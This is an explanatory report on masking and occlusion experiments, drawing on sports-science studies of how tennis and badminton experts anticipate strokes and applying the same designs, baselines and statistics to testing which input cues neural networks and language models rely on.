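# Occlusion-style experiments for finding which cues models rely on

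## How masking experiments work and where they come from

A masking experiment tests what a prediction relies on. The experimenter hides part of the evidence, asks for the prediction again and measures how much worse it gets. Sports scientists, who call the method occlusion, have used it since at least the 1960s to study how skilled players anticipate an opponent's actions. Machine-learning researchers have run the same kind of test on neural networks since the early 2010s. Researchers in both fields are looking for cues. A cue is any nameable part or property of the input that could inform the prediction, such as a server's arm, the background of a photograph or a hint in a prompt.

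The return of serve in tennis shows why sports researchers took up the question. A serve hit at 200 km/h leaves the returner less than 600 milliseconds (ms), according to *Relationship between Split-Step Timing and Leg Stiffness in World-Class Tennis Players* (Mecheri, Laffaye and colleagues, 2019). Mecheri and colleagues filmed 22 world-class players returning somewhat slower serves and found that the racket first moved towards the ball 187 ms after the server struck it. The returner therefore sees a little of the flight before moving, but has to choose a side long before most of it has happened. In a count of professional matches that the paper cites, elite players moved before the opponent's stroke on fewer than one first serve in ten. Still, seeing the opponent seems to help. In a 2005 experiment by Shim and co-workers, skilled players responded sooner to balls from a live opponent than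 to balls from a concealed machine.

That last comparison already has the logic of a masking experiment, since it removes the opponent and keeps the ball. If hiding something makes a prediction worse, the predictor was probably using it. But a mask can also make predictions worse by distracting the viewer or making the scene look odd, and a mask that does no harm may have covered useful information that the viewer could also get from elsewhere in the scene. Much of the skill in running these experiments lies in ruling out such explanations.

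### Tennis serves and badminton strokes

In 1978 Jones and Miles showed tennis players film of serves that stopped 42 ms before the racket met the ball, and asked where the ball would land. Experts did better than chance, and better than intermediate players and novices (Jalali, Martin and colleagues, 2018, *Classification Videos Reveal the Visual Information Driving Complex Real-World Speeded Decisions*). Because the film ended before contact, the experts must have relied on earlier cues. *Pickup of Essential Kinematics Underpins Expert Perception of Movement Patterns* (Abernethy and Zawi, 2007) mentions racket-sport work of the same kind by Enberg from 1968.

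In temporal occlusion, the experimenter ends the input at a chosen point and asks for a prediction from what came before. This can show that useful information had arrived by a certain moment, but not where in the picture it was. To find where, experimenters use spatial occlusion, which hides a chosen part of the picture while the rest stays visible. *Attributes of Expert Anticipation Should Inform the Design of Virtual Reality Simulators* (Müller, Dekker and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual equipment. Temporal occlusion uses a black frame that ends the video, or glasses that switch from clear to opaque, while spatial occlusion uses a mask over, for example, the opponent's racket.

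*The Relationship Between Expertise and Visual Search Strategy in a Racquet Sport* (Abernethy and Russell, 1987) used both on the same badminton strokes. The experts were 15 players from the Commonwealth Games in Brisbane, and the novices were 16 physical education students. The film showed a provincial-level player from roughly the receiver's position, with the camera 1.70 m above the court. After each clip, the viewer marked a cross on a scale drawing of the court, and the score was the distance in metres between the cross and where the shuttle landed.

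In the first half of the film, 32 strokes appeared with five different endings:

- 167 ms before the racket met the shuttle;
- 83 ms before contact;
- at contact;
- 83 ms after contact;
- after the whole outward flight.

In the second half, participants watched the same 32 strokes again, but this time every stroke ended at contact and a mask covered one part of the picture throughout. The mask covered the racket and the arm holding it, the racket alone, the head and face, the lower body, or a patch of irrelevant background. The background mask was the control. It should reveal any disturbance caused by the mere presence of a mask, so Abernethy and Russell measured the harm from each of the other masks against it.

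Experts made smaller errors than novices at every ending except the earliest. The experts' error fell between 167 and 83 ms before contact, while the novices' error began to fall only in the last 83 ms. Masking the racket raised the error of both groups. Masking the arm as well raised the experts' error further but not the novices', and the experts then no longer had a significant lead.

The two halves of the experiment are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Abernethy and Zawi point out that the arm moves most between 167 and 83 ms before contact, the same period in which only the experts improved, and that the racket moves most after that. However, the sample is small and drawn from the 55 players in a companion paper from the same year, so the agreement between the two papers is not an independent replication.

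Masks over the head and the lower body made no difference to either group. Abernethy and Zawi offer two possible explanations. Either those regions carry no reliable advance information, or they carry information that the racket and other visible parts also supply. In the second case, players could still be learning from an opponent's legs even though masking them has no effect.

### Availability and reliance

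The arm result illustrates the difference between availability and reliance, which the rest of this report depends on. A cue is available if it carries information about the outcome, regardless of who or what uses it. A particular person or model relies on a cue if their prediction changes when the cue changes.

Experts and novices watched the same film of a badminton player. The experts did worse when the player's arm was hidden, so the arm must have carried information about the stroke. The novices did no worse, so they were not relying on the arm even when they could see it. Abernethy and Russell attributed the difference to the experts' knowledge of how the arm's movement relates to the stroke that follows, which the novices lacked.

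Abernethy and Russell recorded eye movements during the film and found that where people looked did not reveal which cues they relied on. Experts kept their eyes on the region of the racket and arm for 66 to 70 per cent of the viewing time, depending on the cut-off, and novices for 61 to 67 per cent. The order and length of fixations did not differ substantially between the groups either, yet the groups differed clearly in what they could do with what they saw. When the mask covered both racket and arm, people still looked at the place where these should have been for about 64 per cent of the time. The equipment could not distinguish a glance at the forearm from a glance at the racket head, so it may have missed a finer difference in gaze.

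Asking people which cues they use is not much more reliable. The players' estimates agreed with the broad ranking, in which the racket region mattered more than the head, trunk or legs. But Müller and colleagues report that the experts said they relied on the contact between racket and shuttle, while the occlusion results showed that they used the arm.

A neural network, too, may not rely on every cue available to it. A photograph labelled "cow" may show both a cow and a meadow, and in most collections of photographs either would help to predict the label. Counting how often cows stand in meadows measures how available the meadow is as a cue, but to test whether the network relies on it, researchers have to change the meadow and check whether the network's answer changes.

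### Chance level and information pick-up

An accuracy score is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the score a person would get by guessing. If serves go left and right equally often, someone who never watches the film will be right half the time, and with four equally common outcomes, a quarter of the time. The chance level is higher when the outcomes are uneven. If 70 per cent of serves go wide, someone who always answers "wide" will score 70 per cent.

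*Information accrual from the period preceding racket-ball contact for tennis ground strokes* (Jalali, Martin and colleagues, 2019) sets out the reasoning. People can beat chance only if the film still contains something to guide them, and their accuracy should fall towards chance as the experimenter removes it. A score above chance therefore shows that the remaining film held information and that the viewer used some of it. A score at chance is less informative, because the film may still have held information that a better viewer could use.

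People who are only guessing can score above chance by luck. Someone guessing between two equally likely answers on 60 clips will get 37 or more right, or 62 per cent, about one time in twenty. A score of at least 54.4 per cent on 384 clips is equally rare, as is one of at least 50.8 per cent on 10,000 clips. With more trials, a smaller advantage over chance can count as real. In their 2019 study, Jalali and colleagues excluded players who scored below 55 per cent from their main averages, which left 27 of 34 players in the experiment on timing and 24 of 34 in the one on location. They argued that someone who cannot do the task has no sources of information to reveal.

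Beating chance at a given cut-off shows that useful information arrived at some time before it. Comparing neighbouring cut-offs narrows down when. If accuracy is higher when the film stops at contact than when it stops 83 ms earlier, the extra 83 ms contained useful information. Abernethy and Zawi infer information pick-up within a time window only if prediction at the end of the window is better than chance and error has fallen significantly since the start.

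Both conditions must hold. If a feint makes a viewer wrong 60 per cent of the time and a few more frames bring the error down to 50, error has fallen but the viewer still cannot predict the stroke. If a viewer is right 70 per cent of the time at two consecutive cut-offs, accuracy is well above chance, but the frames in between have not measurably improved it.

Abernethy and Zawi found something close to both cases when they showed the 1987 film to 12 players and coaches from the Malaysian national training squad and 12 recreational players. This time participants had to predict whether the stroke would go cross-court or down the line, so chance was 50 per cent. The experts beat chance at all five cut-offs, but their error did not change significantly between 167 and 83 ms before contact. They had evidently picked up something before the first cut-off and nothing further in the next window.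 The recreational players beat chance at 167 ms but not at 83 ms. Abernethy and Zawi suspect that these players misread the movement in between, or that it deceived them.

This differs from the 1987 result, where the experts improved in exactly that window. Abernethy and Zawi suggest that their stronger experts already had the information they needed before it began. The change of task may also have contributed, since a cross on a drawing of the court records how far the shuttle travels as well as its direction. Either way, when experts pick up a cue depends on which experts are tested and what they have to predict, and the same caution will apply to models.

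### What a network takes in and puts out

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and after that they normally stay fixed. The input is also a set of numbers. The image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. It outputs one score for each of the 1,000 kinds of object in its training set.

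A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With *s* for the score of a class:

probability of class *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all classes *j*

For example, scores of 5, 3 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

A language model works on text in the same general way. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and running again.

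Classifiers output probabilities, which makes masking experiments more convenient than occlusion experiments in sport. A badminton player who circles "cross-court" gives one of two answers, without showing how sure they are. If a mask lowers a classifier's probability for the correct class from 0.95 to 0.60, the predicted class stays the same, but the experimenter can still measure the drop from a single image.

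Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier recognised the object in a picture or only its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class with the square at each position. These values form a map that looks much like the output of an attribution method, which scores each part of an input for its share in one prediction.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures shows a Pomeranian dog with a ball. For most positions of the masking square, the most probable label was "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, that probability dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the network was locating objects and not just using the surrounding scene. That is a fair conclusion for the three photographs they print, but these don't show how often the network relies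 on the background in the other images it can classify.

### From the sports laboratory to the model

Sports scientists also use two other procedures. The first replaces a cue instead of removing it. In their 2019 paper, Jalali and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cañal-Bruland and co-workers gave a stick-figure tennis player the arm and racket of a different shot, which confused experts trying to predict the direction of the stroke. The second chooses what to hide at random. Ordinary occlusion depends on researchers' hunches about what to hide, so they never test cues they don't suspect. In their 2018 study, Jalali and colleagues therefore covered tennis videos and let players see them only through soft-edged windows at random places or moments. They then compared the windows on correct trials with those on incorrect trials to find where the useful information had been.

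All four procedures carry over to models.

| Procedure in sport | Counterpart for a model | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the film before or at contact | Truncating a text or other sequence | By when is there enough to predict from? |
| Hiding a limb or the racket | Masking a region of an image or a span of text | Which part does the prediction rest on? |
| Swapping in the arm and racket of another stroke | Swapping in content from another example | Does the prediction follow the cue when the cue points elsewhere? |
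| Opening windows of visibility at random | Applying random masks | Which parts matter when nobody has chosen suspects beforehand? |

The parallel is close enough for most lessons of design to transfer, but a model is a different kind of subject in two respects.

First, unlike a person, a model can take the test thousands of times without tiring or learning from it. *Effects of progressive temporal-occlusion training on early anticipation of forehand drop-shot direction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), a badminton study, shows how much effort goes into limiting these effects in people. Each student watched 240 clips per test, in four blocks with rests between them. Each clip appeared once, at one cut-off, and the tests before and after training used different clips. These precautions make sense because practice changes the players. After eight weeks of training on clips that ended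 earlier and earlier, students had gained more accuracy than a comparison group that practised on longer clips, with the clearest differences at contact and 40 ms before it.

With this precaution, comparing cut-offs also means comparing different clips. The 1987 film avoided that by showing every stroke at every cut-off, but a viewer might then see a stroke in full before seeing it cut short. Testing a model with fixed weights avoids both problems, because the same input can be run at every cut-off and under every mask without earlier runs affecting later ones. For a language model, this holds only if each trial starts from a fresh context, since anything earlier in the conversation is part of the input.

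Masking experiments can require many runs of the network. *Visualizing the processing in the input*, from Fleuret's course notes, moves a square of 32 by 32 pixels to every location in an image, and each location requires a complete run. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that means 37,249 runs if the square stays inside the frame. Moving the square 16 pixels at a time reduces the number to 169. A computer can handle either number, but a human participant, such as a badminton player, would not sit through even 169 trials for every photograph in a collection. Even ten thousand runs on a single image only show how the network handles that image, so a claim about its general behavior needs many different images.

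The second difference is that the experimenter can read a model's internals. While the grey square moved, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the activity of a feature map, a group of units inside the network that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. For each picture, they chose the map that responded most strongly when nothing was covered. In a photograph of a dog, that map responded to the face, and its activity fell when the face was covered. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct label depended most on the wheel. Similarly, the novices looked at both the racket and the arm, but their predictions drew on the racket alone.

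## Designing the study: the prediction, the suspected cues and the baselines

Before masking anything, the experimenter has to choose which output to measure, list the suspected cues, say what result would count against each suspicion, and work out how many examples the test needs. These decisions determine much of what a masking experiment can show. The main example later in this section is two networks that predict the direction of penalty kicks. The papers that introduced them compare several versions of each network but don't mask the input of a trained one.

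### Choosing the output to measure

Accuracy, the share of examples a model gets right, is easy to understand, and it may be the only measure available for a model that returns only text. But it misses partial reliance on a cue, because masking the cue lowers accuracy only when it changes the model's top answer from correct to incorrect.

In the previous section's example, the three classes had scores of 5, 3 and 0. If a mask lowers the correct class's score from 5 to 4, the answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. But the probability of the correct class falls from 0.876 to 0.721, and the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest competing score, falls from 2 to 1.

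Probability also has a weakness, since it can barely change when the model is already confident. If the correct class had started at 10, the same loss of one point would have lowered its probability only from 0.9990 to 0.9974, while the margin would again have fallen by 1. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports all of these measures for an image classifier, along with the flip rate, the share of examples whose top class changes. The flip rate is useful because a mask can correct some answers while making others wrong, leaving accuracy unchanged.

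*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) gives a real example of this measurement problem, although Xu disabled parts of language models instead of hiding parts of their input. The models had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, so the right next word is the recipient's name. In one model, Xu disabled five attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word's position to another. The margin between the right name and the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points, so the heads would have looked irrelevant if Xu had measured only accuracy.

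Accuracy is even less useful when a model already scores zero. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on simple sums and on repeating a word from a list. The model scored 0.0 per cent on the sums, so no intervention could have lowered its accuracy. On the lists it scored 99.5 per cent, although the average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. Its confidence on the lists could therefore fall a long way before its accuracy dropped.

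*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends recording several measures and, where they disagree, trusting the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. (Activation patching overwrites some of a network's internal values with values from another input.) It also warns that this difference can improve because the wrong answer's score has fallen. A mask that disrupts the model can therefore appear to help on examples the model was getting wrong, so the separate scores need checking too.

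The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched a larger GPT-2 model in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the last token of a sentence's subject appeared more important when they measured probability than when they measured score difference. An experimenter who chooses the measure after seeing the results can choose the one that supports their suspicion. A sensible default is to name the margin as the main measure in advance and report accuracy alongside it.

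### Deciding what would count against a suspicion

For each suspected cue, the experimenter should write down how they will change the input, what they expect to happen if the model relies on the cue, and what result would count against the model relying on it.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied language models used as judges, which read the log of another AI system's run and name the step where it went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's makers had inserted an error into each run. As a side effect, the system's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of them. Always picking the last step with written reasoning would therefore be right 99.7 per cent of the time, regardless of what the steps said.

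The stopping point was clearly available as a cue, and Xu and Gao tested whether models relied on it by filling the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning. This moved the stopping point to the end of the log and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0, and none of their 361 correct answers at the old stopping point moved to the new one. Small models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's own labels lost between 31 and 99 points. A simple classifier that could not see where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points when the text was added, so the text itself explains only a little of the small models' loss.

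However, the trained judges rarely moved their answers to the new stopping point either. At most 8.4 per cent of the relevant answers moved there, and most of the wrong ones were elsewhere after the error. If Xu and Gao had decided beforehand that reliance means the answer follows the cue, they would have concluded that models did not rely on the cue even though they did much worse without it. A loss of accuracy or margin, compared with a control, should also count as reliance.

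A non-significant result is also not enough to rule out a cue. GPT-4.1's loss of 4.2 points had a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to 8.4 points, which excludes a collapse but is compatible with modest reliance on the cue. If the experimenter decides in advance that a loss under 3 points is negligible, the cue is ruled out only when the whole interval lies below 3 points.

### Full input, no input and a control mask

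Every study needs the score on the full input, since that is what the experimenter subtracts the masked score from.

To find out how the model scores with no input, the experimenter hides everything, for example by sending blank frames. The model may still get some answers correct by default, for instance by always answering "right", so this score is the baseline for judging results on partly masked clips. If it is higher than the model would get by always giving the most common correct answer, the model is still getting information about the correct answers, perhaps from the length of the clip.

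The third baseline is a mask over something irrelevant, like the patch of background in Abernethy and Russell's badminton film. It should match the main mask in size, shape, filling and duration. Ideally it should also change the picture about as much, because covering plain grass disturbs an image less than covering a moving leg. Since the masked area is only assumed to be irrelevant, it is safer to use several areas.

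An experiment on a model need not stop at a few random controls. Huang disabled the five heads that seemed most important for the word lists, which lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412 per head. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029, and no set reached 0.412. Xu disabled selected heads in one model and cut its accuracy at continuing sequences, such as days of the week, by 81 points. Disabling random sets of heads from the same layers cut it by an average of 57.5 points across ten sets, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so much of the damage would have occurred whichever heads Xu had picked there.

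It also helps to check that the mask hides what it should. Huang found existing code that was supposed to switch off one attention head but acted after the network had mixed the heads' outputs. None of the five heads ranked most important using the faulty code were in the top five using the corrected code. For images, the equivalent check is to save and inspect the masked picture as the network receives it, after any cropping and resizing.

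### Training a new model on part of the input

Another kind of baseline requires a new model. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a part of the input.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

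If the new model beats the commonest answer, the chosen part predicts the outcome on its own.

Work on language inference in 2018 made the method well known. Each example in this task has a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, which the model must label as entailed by the premise, contradicted by it, or neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises that the task is supposed to require. It got 67.0 per cent right on SNLI, a large dataset where always guessing the most common label would score 34.3 per cent. The people paid to write the hypotheses had left clues, often using "nobody" or "sleeping" in contradictions and general words like "animal" and "outdoors" in entailments. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues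 (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0 per cent on the same dataset and did better than guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried.

A dataset can contain such clues even if a model scores poorly on part of the input. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D and contradiction if it contained F. Neither half alone revealed the label, but a model that saw both could score 100 per cent without understanding a sentence. They found a milder case in the real data, where a model that saw only hypotheses scored 70.1 per cent and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6. With "camera" as the extra word, the model correctly labelled "The young boy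 is crying" a contradiction, and similar training examples describe children smiling at cameras.

A high score can also mislead, because it shows that the cue is available to some model, which need not be the model under study. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that full-input models rely heavily on the clues, because these models did much worse on the examples their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested reliance more directly. They took examples that a simpler model could solve, mostly without the premise, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. Their full-input model did use the premise, though not always enough to reach the new label.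 It gave that label in 76 to 90 per cent of cases for five of the six kinds of change, and in 42 per cent for the change from neutral to entailment.

Multiple-choice questions raise the same problem for current models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer choices without the question. All of them beat random guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7 per cent right on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some models tried to work out the missing question, which is not simply cheating. On ARC, their guess matched the original question in 83 per cent of the cases they answered correctly and 9 per cent of those they answered incorrectly.

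How much a model extracts from the choices also depends on its training. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small model only the choices from a ten-option benchmark. It scored 23 per cent when they just prompted it and 41 per cent after they trained it on choices alone.

None of these scores shows what a model does when it can see the question. To test this, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, paired questions that had the same two choices but different right answers. A model that ignored the question would score 50 per cent. The 12 models ranked in nearly the same order on these pairs as on the original questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Balepur and Rudinger concluded that the models' ranks did not depend mainly on the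 choices. But the order would also hold if all the models relied on the choices to a similar degree, so the result is better evidence about differences between models than about any one model. Studies of written reasoning need a related control, the score from the question alone, which a later section covers.

### Two penalty-kick predictors

Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Soccer Penalty Kick Direction Using Human Action Recognition*, tried 22 existing video networks as the basis for a predictor. The best reached 63.9 per cent on left or right, and the real goalkeepers chose the correct side on 54.2 per cent of the same kicks. But 303 of the 532 kicks went right, so always answering "right" would score 57.0 per cent. The lead over that baseline is 7 points, not 14. (The paper also reports that the two-way classifier got 64.2 per cent of left kicks and 86.5 per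 cent of right kicks correct. Those figures imply about 77 per cent overall, so they can't describe the same result as the 63.9.)

The comparison with goalkeepers is also uneven, because each clip includes eight frames after the kick, which may show the leg's follow-through, while a goalkeeper usually has to commit sooner. The obvious test is to end the clips at contact and see how much of the 7 points remains. Freire-Obregón and colleagues also report that adding the player's kicking foot and the side of the pitch the kick is on as inputs improves the result by 2 to 3 points, so this information is useful. To measure how much the trained network relies on these inputs, one would enter the wrong foot and leave the video unchanged.

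Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe (2025), in *Predicting Penalty Kick Direction Using Multi-Modal Deep Learning with Pose-Guided Attention*, report 89 per cent on left, middle or right. Their dataset has 755 kicks, but the test set has only 113, of which the network got 101 right. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 82 to 94 per cent. The network receives eight frames from before contact, plus the positions of 17 points on the kicker's body. They trained three reduced versions for comparison:

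| Version | Correct out of 113 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Body points only | 77 | 68.1% |
| Images only | 85 | 75.2% |
| Both, without the module that uses pose to direct attention | 93 | 82.3% |
| Full network | 101 | 89.4% |

This is partial-input training. It shows that the images and the body points can each support a fairly good prediction. It does not show how much the full network relies on each, because each version learned separately to predict from the input it had. Combining the two improves the prediction, but the body points may still add little new information, because software extracted them from the same footage. They may mainly make the kicker's posture easier to learn from roughly 530 training clips.

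The same caution applies to the versions that stop earlier in the run-up, which scored 76 and 60 per cent. Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe trained a new network for each stopping point, so these scores measure how well a network can learn to predict from that much of the run-up, not the point at which the prediction of the network that scored 89 per cent is fixed.

A masking study would keep the full network's weights fixed and change its input. It might start with these suspicions:

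| Suspected cue | Change to the input | Result against reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker's hips and legs | Mask them in every frame and blank the matching body points | Margin falls no more than under equally large masks elsewhere |
| Body points as a whole | Keep the images but supply points from a kick to the other side | Answers stay the same and the margin hardly moves |
| Goalkeeper's early movement | Mask the goalkeeper in every frame | Margin falls no more than under equally large masks elsewhere |

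The first test needs both changes because, if the experimenter masked the legs only in the images, the network could still get their position from the body points. The goalkeeper belongs on the list because some kickers wait for the goalkeeper to move and then choose a side. According to earlier research cited by Freire-Obregón and colleagues, this happens in 14 to 22 per cent of kicks. A network that relied on the goalkeeper would be of little use for training goalkeepers to read the kicker, which is the purpose Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe have in mind.

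### How many examples are enough

The number of examples depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an accuracy *p*₁ against a chance level *p*₀, a standard approximation is:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The 1.96 sets the two-sided 5 per cent level, at which a model that is only guessing produces a false alarm in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test detects a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. Distinguishing 58 per cent accuracy from 50 takes [(0.980 + 0.415) / 0.08]², or about 300 trials. Distinguishing 54 per cent from 50 takes about 1,200, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. With 113 trials, the lowest accuracy that the test can distinguish from 50 per cent at the same level and power is about 63 per cent.

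These trials must be independent, but trials that use different masks on the same clip are not, because a clip that is easy under one mask tends to be easy under the others. Suppose an experimenter applies ten masks to each of 30 clips, and the results for any two masks on the same clip have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 trials are then equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent ones.

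The simplest remedy is to average the results within each clip and treat the clip as the unit of analysis. If several clips show the same player or come from the same match, the player or match may be the better unit. Xu and Gao handled a similar problem by grouping all logs of the same task. They repeatedly drew whole groups at random, recalculated the score each time, and based their confidence intervals on the spread of those scores.

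### Pairing and testing many cues

The experimenter can run the model on the same examples with and without the mask, then analyse the change within each example and ignore how hard the examples are. If the margins with and without the mask have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − *r*. With a correlation of 0.9, a paired test needs about a tenth as many examples per condition as a comparison between two separate sets.

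For right and wrong answers, the usual paired method is McNemar's test, which uses only the examples where the two conditions disagree. Totals are not enough for this test. In the penalty-kick results, the attention module raised the number of correct predictions from 93 to 101. If the full network got the same 93 right and eight more, the split is 8 to 0, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (*p* = 0.008). If it instead gained 18 kicks and lost 10, the totals would be the same but *p* would be 0.18. Publishing the result for every example lets readers tell these cases apart.

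Testing many cues creates the opposite danger, which is finding too much. With 20 irrelevant cues and independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. There are three common corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests.
- **Holm** compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses less.
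- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false alarms among the cues it reports, which suits a first search for suspects.

If five cues have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, Bonferroni correction keeps one of them, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. The sample size calculation should also account for the correction. With five cues and Bonferroni, distinguishing 58 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 450 trials, compared with 300 without correction. Random masks need permutation tests, which are covered later with the method.

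Choosing the best of many models calls for the same correction. Freire-Obregón and colleagues tried 22 networks and report 63.9 per cent for the best, against a baseline of 57.0 per cent. If the 532 kicks count as independent, that difference has a *p*-value of about 0.001. Multiplying by 22 gives about 0.03, so the lead probably isn't just a result of picking the luckiest network.

An alternative is to choose suspects using one half of the data and test them on the other. Huang chose the five heads on 100 word lists and found that their effect held up on another 100. It was less clear whether the heads mattered more for the lists than for the sums (*p* = 0.078). Huang then committed to a single larger run with 500 examples, in which the difference shrank and the *p*-value rose to 0.274.

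## Finding when a prediction forms by cutting the input short

After choosing an output measure, baselines and a list of suspected cues, an experimenter can start with temporal occlusion, the simplest kind of masking. This involves cutting the input off at several points to find out when the prediction forms.

### The procedure

A study of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose cut-offs that separate the events that might carry information, such as the ball toss and the backswing in a tennis serve.
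2. Cut every example at every cut-off. Include the complete input, and one cut so early that nothing useful has happened yet.
3. Ask for the prediction after each cut, always in the same way, and record the margin as well as the answer.
4. Plot the average score against the cut-off and mark the chance level.
5. Compare neighbouring cut-offs on the same examples to find where the score rises.

Choosing the cut-offs takes some knowledge of the event. According to *Returning Serve in Tennis*, an interview study with professional players, the last 600 ms before a server hits the ball contain several known cues: how far to the side the toss goes, how deeply the knees bend, and how the trunk and arm rotate. If one cut-off comes before the knees bend and the next comes after the arm has swung, a rise in accuracy between them could be due to either movement.

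The spacing of the cut-offs also limits what a study can find. Gao and colleagues placed their badminton cut-offs 40 ms apart. In earlier work that Jalali and colleagues describe, experts could already predict the direction of a tennis ground stroke 120 ms before contact, and their predictions improved at 80 ms and again at 40 ms. Cut-offs 300 ms apart would have shown all of this as a single rise in accuracy. With a model, the experimenter can cut the input at every frame or token.

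The average curve can hide how single predictions form. Suppose a model's answer on each of ten clips jumps from a coin flip to certainty at one frame, but at a different frame for each clip. The average will climb steadily from 50 to 100 per cent, although no prediction formed gradually. It therefore helps to record a commitment point for each example, which is the earliest cut after which the model's answer no longer changes. If the answers at seven successive cuts are left, right, right, left, right, right and right, the commitment point is the fifth cut. (A later section applies the same idea to a model's written reasoning, by stopping it partway and demanding an answer.)

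### Does the extra film help, or the extra time?

When a film stops later, viewers see more of the stroke but also have longer to look and think, and either could explain why their accuracy rises. Farrow, Abernethy and Jackson (2005), in *Probing Expert Anticipation With the Temporal Occlusion Paradigm*, set out to separate the two explanations. They edited each of 16 tennis serves in nine ways and showed the resulting 144 clips to 11 skilled players and 16 novices, who circled "left" or "right" after each clip.

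Five of the nine versions used progressive cut-offs. The film ran without a break until 900, 600 or 300 ms before the racket met the ball, until contact, or until 300 ms after it. The other four used a moving window, which shows a fixed-length clip from different points of the sequence. Viewers saw the server getting ready, then a blank screen, then 300 ms of the serve. The 300 ms clip ended 600 or 300 ms before contact, at contact, or 300 ms after it.

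If accuracy rose only because viewers had more time, it should have risen less with the window, which always lasted 300 ms. Averaged over both kinds of clip, the results were:

| View of the serve ended | Correct |
|---|---|
| 600 ms before contact | 58.1% |
| 300 ms before contact | 57.4% |
| At contact | 74.3% |
| 300 ms after contact | 98.3% |

The last two rises were significant for both skilled players and novices. The window lowered overall accuracy from 74.6 per cent with continuous film to 69.5 per cent, but it did not significantly change the pattern across cut-offs. Farrow and colleagues think the interruption itself caused the overall drop. They conclude that players improve at later cut-offs because of what the additional film shows.

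That conclusion is well supported for the large rises around contact, but less so for the earliest cut-off that the two methods share. With continuous film, accuracy rose significantly from 52.6 per cent at 900 ms before contact to 63.3 at 600 ms. Since the average for both methods at 600 ms was 58.1, accuracy with the window must have been only about 53 per cent, although the window showed the same 300 ms of the serve that the film added between those cut-offs. The ten-point gap could be noise, because each person gave only 16 answers per cut-off with each method, or it could mean that players need to see the start of the movement to make sense of what follows.

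The experiment did not find the usual advantage for experts. Skilled players averaged 73.9 per cent and novices 70.1 (*p* = 0.06). In the last 300 ms before contact, skilled players gained 18.8 points and novices 13.7, a difference in the expected direction. Farrow and colleagues suspect that their cut-offs were too far apart, since earlier studies had found the experts' advantage by dividing those 300 ms into shorter intervals. They also suspect that circling an answer on paper draws on less of a player's skill than hitting a ball.

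### The same test on a tennis court

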